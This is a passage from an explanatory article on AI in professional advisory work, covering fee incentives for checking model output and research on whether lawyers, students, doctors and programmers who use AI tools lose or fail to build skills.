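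| Fee for the contract | Client pays | Adviser earns per hour worked | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, without the model | €2,500 | €250 | Take longer |
| Hourly, with the model | €1,500 | €250 | Take longer, or avoid the model |
| Fixed at the old price, with the model | €2,500 | €417 | Check less |
| Fixed at a lower price, with the model | €2,000 | €333 | Check less |

With a fixed fee, the adviser keeps any savings the client doesn't bargain away, and so has a reason to use the best tools. But the adviser also bears the cost of checking. Three more hours of verification would cost the adviser €750 and bring in no extra income, and the client wouldn't notice the difference until something went wrong.

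A results-based fee should fix this by making the adviser share the client's loss, but the share has to be large. Suppose the adviser earns €1,000 plus €3,000 if the project succeeds. Light checking saves 4 hours and lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%. The adviser saves 4 × €250 = €1,000 of time and loses only

0.10 × €3,000 = €300

of expected bonus. Careful work pays only if the bonus exceeds €10,000. Success also depends on things the adviser doesn't control, such as exchange rates. Some advisers can't work this way at all: auditors may not take fees that depend on the result, and expert witnesses generally may not either, because they would have a stake in what they say.

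Practitioners disagree with professional bodies about fixed fees more than those bodies disagree with each other. The ABA thinks charging the same flat fee with a model as without one may be unreasonable if the model makes the work much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* praises the ABA's opinion for accepting that lawyers may use AI, but argues that it "misfires" on fees.

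There is a reasonable case against the ABA's position. A client who agrees to pay €2,500 for a contract wants a good contract, and pays no more if the lawyer finishes early. Lawyers who must hand back every gain have little reason to invest in better tools, and a fixed fee also leaves them with the loss when a 10-hour job takes 15. But this argument holds only if the client can compare prices and knows roughly how the lawyer will do the work. If the lawyer justified the €2,500 by saying that the job takes 10 hours, when it takes 6, the price rests on a false statement.

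### Are clients getting discounts?

Some clients are asking for a share of the savings from AI. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that KPMG had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on such savings. The audit fee for KPMG's international body fell from $416,000 to $357,000, or 14%. This is one small audit, and fees can fall for other reasons, but KPMG will find it awkward to refuse when its own audit clients make the same argument.

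In 2025 the Association of Corporate Counsel and the software company Everlaw surveyed 657 in-house legal professionals, and nearly 60% had noticed no savings from their outside lawyers' use of generative AI. Law firms may have kept the gains, or there may have been little to share once lawyers had checked the output. Everlaw sells AI tools to legal departments, so it benefits if they feel overcharged.

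Large clients are also pressing consultancies for savings, and the firms are changing how they charge. Michael Birshan, who leads McKinsey in the UK and Ireland, said in November 2025 that about a quarter of the firm's global fees came from pricing tied to outcomes. Such pricing suits projects with a measurable result within a year or two, such as cutting a factory's costs. It would work poorly for the Polish study, because if the consultancy advises against entering, there are no sales to measure.

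A client who bargains only over price may get a less thoroughly checked report. If the heat-pump company gets 25% off a fixed fee, the consultancy can recover the money most easily by checking less, and the report will look the same. The client would do better to negotiate the checks along with the price. The contract could specify who opens the sources and who signs off the market share, and give the client access to the record of both.

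## Does regular use weaken the expertise being sold?

A client can negotiate who checks the work, but the check is of little use if that person has lost the skill or never had it. Both count as deskilling. An experienced tax adviser may get worse at research after leaving it to a model for two years, and a trainee who starts with a model may never learn it. More immediately, someone who reads a fluent draft thinks less about the client's case than someone who has to write one.

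To show that experts lose a skill, researchers have to test them without the tool before and after a long period of use. To show that novices fail to develop a skill, they have to compare novices who trained with the tool to novices who trained without it. The tool's effect on the task at hand appears within hours. Several of the best-known experiments with language models lasted an hour or two, so they mainly measure this immediate effect, even when headlines present them as evidence on deskilling.

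### The Minnesota trial

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, expected that students who had used a model would struggle once they lost it. They registered this prediction in advance and tested it in autumn 2025 on about 100 second- and third-year students, who had a financial incentive to do well. Each student played an associate whose partner had asked about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind whoever later owns an object. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes four tasks:

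1. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo setting out the rule. A lottery decided which half of them used Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. They had 10 minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions, without the sources or a model.
3. They had 60 minutes to write a memo applying the rule to a new client's facts. Nobody had a model, but students could consult their own memo from the first task.
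4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone used Gemini.

The professors also told students how to use the model. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says students had to upload the sources and ask for the rule, then read the sources themselves, check the answer and ask follow-up questions.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students with Gemini wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better and finished them faster. When nobody had a model, these students did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better memos on a new client's facts. Their advantage on the later memo disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first. Schwarcz concludes that the model helped students understand the law and that this understanding carried over.

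Another explanation is that students had their first memo in front of them while they wrote the next one. Good notes help even a student who understands no more than anyone else. If the notes caused the advantage, it would also disappear after accounting for their quality. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of what students had learned, and they showed only that the model did no harm. Schwarcz told Law360 in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

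A reader of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports objected that 75 minutes was too short for the students without a model to absorb the material. Schwarcz replied that the sources came to less than 5,000 words and that these students took 69 minutes on average. At 250 words a minute, one reading takes 20 minutes and leaves 55 for a memo of about 750 words. Legal sources usually need more than one reading, though, and the average student without a model had only six minutes left. Schwarcz considers the structure of the tasks more artificial than the time limit, because partners don't usually provide the right sources and divide the job into steps.

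In the final task, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones sometimes got worse. Schwarcz suspects that students were tired and short of time and let the model blur wording they had chosen carefully. He adds that writers easily miss such changes because they already know what they meant. This is plausible, but chance could account for part of the pattern, as it probably did for the BCG consultants who scored badly on the baseline task. No group revised without AI, so the size of that effect is unknown.

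### Able to write the answer, less able to explain it

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each received an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, and was asked to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. Some could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone was asked to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case without the assistant.

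The assistant raised the quality of replies by 1.24 standard deviations for less educated people and by 0.83 for more educated people. In the unaided follow-up, the less educated group still did better than similar people who had never had the assistant, but by only 0.17. The more educated group's gain was small enough to be chance. Neither group was worse off on average after using the assistant, but most of the benefit disappeared when they worked without it. A client who judged these people by their written replies would have greatly overestimated how well they could discuss the problem in a meeting.

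People who used the assistant heavily wrote strong replies whether or not they put in much effort themselves. They did substantially better in the follow-up only if they also kept working on the problem. The researchers did not assign anyone to work hard, so the diligent participants might have done well anyway.

Some of the benefit can last a week. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. Those who used it as a tutor kept their gains. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays, but a week later their unaided essays showed no such advantage. This group was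 tiny, however. If half the students were allowed AI, 70% of those used it, and 9% of the users mainly had it write, then

211 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.09 = about 7 students.

### Experienced practitioners without their tool

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose hospitals had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the live video. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports their main result: in procedures without the AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

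The tool recognises images and is not a language model. The study also compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so changes in the patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen differs from researching a tax question, but it resembles one task advisers do with models, looking for the wrong figure in a draft that seems fine.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes a similar case at an accounting firm that had used software to automate its clients' fixed-asset accounts. The firm discovered that its staff had lost much of their ability to do the work themselves only after it stopped using the software. The study covers one firm and an older kind of software, but it suggests that neither staff nor managers notice the loss while the tool is working.

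The most relevant study of advisers is a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers by David Autor and colleagues, published in September 2026. Its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), shows that the researchers planned from the start to measure skill as well as speed and quality. According to Yao, lawyers wrote better drafts with a specialised AI tool. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than colleagues who had never had it. Juniors who had used it did no better on average, but more of their scores were either good or poor. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

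So experienced people don't always lose skill. Yao also mentions a call centre where staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. The patent lawyers and call-centre staff had tools that suggested wording they could study and reuse. The tool in the colonoscopy study only showed doctors where to look, which may teach less. That is a guess, since these studies differ in many other ways.

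### Eight years of programmers' practice

Yao tried to measure the effect on learners over years instead of hours. The study follows 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and compete. The site doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, namely more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections.

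Among users who had not entered two elite contests, those whose practice shifted more towards the AI pattern after ChatGPT's release tended to improve more slowly. The difference was about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear link among people who had reached those contests, which ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among the newest contestants at the university-level contest, those with the largest shift even tended to score higher.

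Yao's explanation is that some learners let AI do the practice for them while others use it to practise more effectively, and that the supervised contests keep out those who let it do the work. The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant, and it could shrink to almost nothing if different kinds of people stopped using the site. Contestants also have coaches and teammates. Yao says the study does not establish that AI erodes skill, or by how much.

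Two juniors who use a language model can hand in equally good memos while only one of them is learning. Their firm has to test them without the model to find out which one.

### Why the results differ

| People | Time with the tool | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota law students | Up to 75 minutes | No worse on questions, better on a memo |
| Adults in Argentina | Around 20 minutes | Slightly better if less educated, otherwise no clear difference |
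| Undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Better at once, and by less a week later |
| Patent lawyers | Three months | Seniors better, juniors no different on average |
| Colonoscopy doctors (image recognition) | Months | Worse than before |

Length of exposure probably explains part of the difference, because 75 minutes is too short to lose research skills. But it can't explain all of it, since the senior patent lawyers improved over three months. Schwarcz considers long-term loss of skill the biggest risk and says there is still no data on it.

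It also matters whether the tool explains or just gives the answer. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Turkish high schools by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Yao describes. Pupils who practised mathematics with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% better grades in practice but 17% worse grades in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions also raised practice grades, and pupils who used it did not do worse in the exam.

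The evidence on when to use a language model is mixed. In the Minnesota study, using one helped at the start and sometimes did harm at the end. But Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a model gained the most on a later unaided task. The Minnesota students had to read the sources after seeing the model's answer, so both groups did some thinking of their own, which may matter more than when they used the model.

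### Prompts that make users stop and think

In October 2026, Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether software can encourage this kind of thinking. They had 297 office workers and other professionals write two briefs with an AI writing tool. For the first brief, about half used a version that prompted them to specify their goal and break the task into steps before it wrote anything. Everyone used the plain version for the second.

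People who had to answer the questions produced a first brief that was better organised and easier to act on. Their second briefs were also better, and they gave the tool clearer goals and steps without being asked. There was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later, but they rated the tool as less helpful and more tiring.

Everyone used AI for both briefs, so the experiment shows that people learned to direct a model better but doesn't show that they write better without one. The second brief also came in the same session as the first, and the researchers had not preregistered the study. Still, the ratings show that people disliked the version that improved their work, much as programmers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A firm that lets staff vote on its tools may therefore well end up with the one that teaches them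 least.

### Who learns to check the research?

At the US law firm Quinn Emanuel, junior lawyers used to spend days researching and writing memos with a citation for every sentence. Senior lawyers then took what they needed for their briefs. Kercher, a partner, told Fortune (2025) that AI had let the firm "invert" this process, and that one Claude model wrote better than most of his associates. Even if he is right, writing those memos also taught junior lawyers to judge whether a memo was good.

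When a model writes the first draft, the junior becomes its reviewer, but reviewing takes the expertise that drafting used to build. Cline (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that lawyers often struggle to understand a model's answer on an unfamiliar issue well enough to evaluate it, and that juniors struggle most.

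Surgery has already had a similar problem. Yao cites Beane's (2019) research on robotic surgery, in which the expert at the console controls the operation and needs the trainee less. The approved training methods stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn. A consulting partner who finishes the heat-pump study with a model instead of an analyst is in a similar position to that surgeon.

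A weak reviewer can cancel the gain from using a model. In the earlier example of a 10-hour memo, with a light check and a missed error that costs 100 hours, the model saved 3.4 hours because the reviewer missed only 10% of faulty drafts. If a reviewer who has never done the research misses 30%, the result is

12 − [1 + 3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 100] = −2.3 hours,

so the firm would do better without the model.

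Suppose the firm makes a junior write 10 of their 50 memos a year by hand. Each takes 10 hours instead of the 5.6 hours of prompting, checking and repair, so the practice adds 44 hours a year, or €4,400 at €100 an hour. If it lowers the share of faults the junior misses from 30% to 10%, it saves 5.6 hours on every memo they later review, and the firm recovers the cost after about eight memos. The 30% and 10% are invented, and nobody knows whether ten memos a year would be enough to produce such an improvement.

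A firm that trains its juniors well may also lose the benefit, since they can leave for a rival. Schwarcz, admitting to some cynicism, says many law firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. If each firm waits for others to train juniors, the profession could run short of people who can check a model's work.

Law schools can do some of this training. Schwarcz bans AI for first-year students, examines them without computers that could access it, and thinks training with AI should start in the second year. University of Chicago Law School's *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026) describes an AI module in the first-year research and writing course, alongside a commitment that students learn to think without AI. Both approaches reflect the judgement of experienced teachers rather than trial results.

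Chess is an encouraging precedent. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Tournaments ban computers, so players have to learn the moves themselves. Bar and accountancy exams have a similar effect, but management consultants have no compulsory exam. A consultancy could create its own by asking juniors to correct a model's market study with planted errors, then defend their version without their laptops.

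### Skills that nobody misses

In Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears*, Claudia Ray, a Kirkland & Ellis partner and member of an American Bar Association task force, asks whether AI will produce new lawyers "who are simply worse at their jobs". People have asked the same about earlier tools. Few accountants can now add a long column of figures quickly by hand, and few young lawyers have traced a case through printed digests. Their clients are no worse off, and the time saved has gone into more useful work.

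Yao accepts that losing a routine skill looks harmless if the tool is always available and reliable. A calculator meets that condition. Satellite navigation nearly does, but in the 2010s the US Navy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars because an enemy could disrupt the satellites. Language models are nearly always available, but they make errors that someone has to catch.

People can sometimes judge work that they can't do, as film critics do. In other cases they can't, and someone who doesn't read Polish is no use for checking a Polish translation. Whether research is more like film or more like Polish is the main point in dispute, and a long trial could settle it. A firm could assign its trainees by lottery to do their research with a model from the first day, or by hand for the first year and with a model after that. Two years later it would give everyone three tests:

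- researching a question without a model
- finding planted errors in a model's draft
- producing advice with the best model available

If the trainees who started with a model did worse only at unaided research, firms could let that skill go, like adding columns by hand. If they also missed more of the planted errors, the critics would be right, because the firm would have lost its ability to check for errors. For experienced staff, the firm could repeat the unaided test every year and give two weeks of practice to anyone whose score had dropped, to see how quickly the skill returned.

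Such a trial would be difficult to run well. Many of METR's programmers avoided doing tasks without AI, and trainees might cheat to avoid working without it too. Most people who graduated in 2026 have had ChatGPT since their first year at university, so those who start by hand will already have some experience with it. Schwarcz says he can't afford to pay 100 lawyers for even three hours of an experiment. A large accounting firm already pays thousands of trainees, so it could run the trial for little more than the cost of the slower work.
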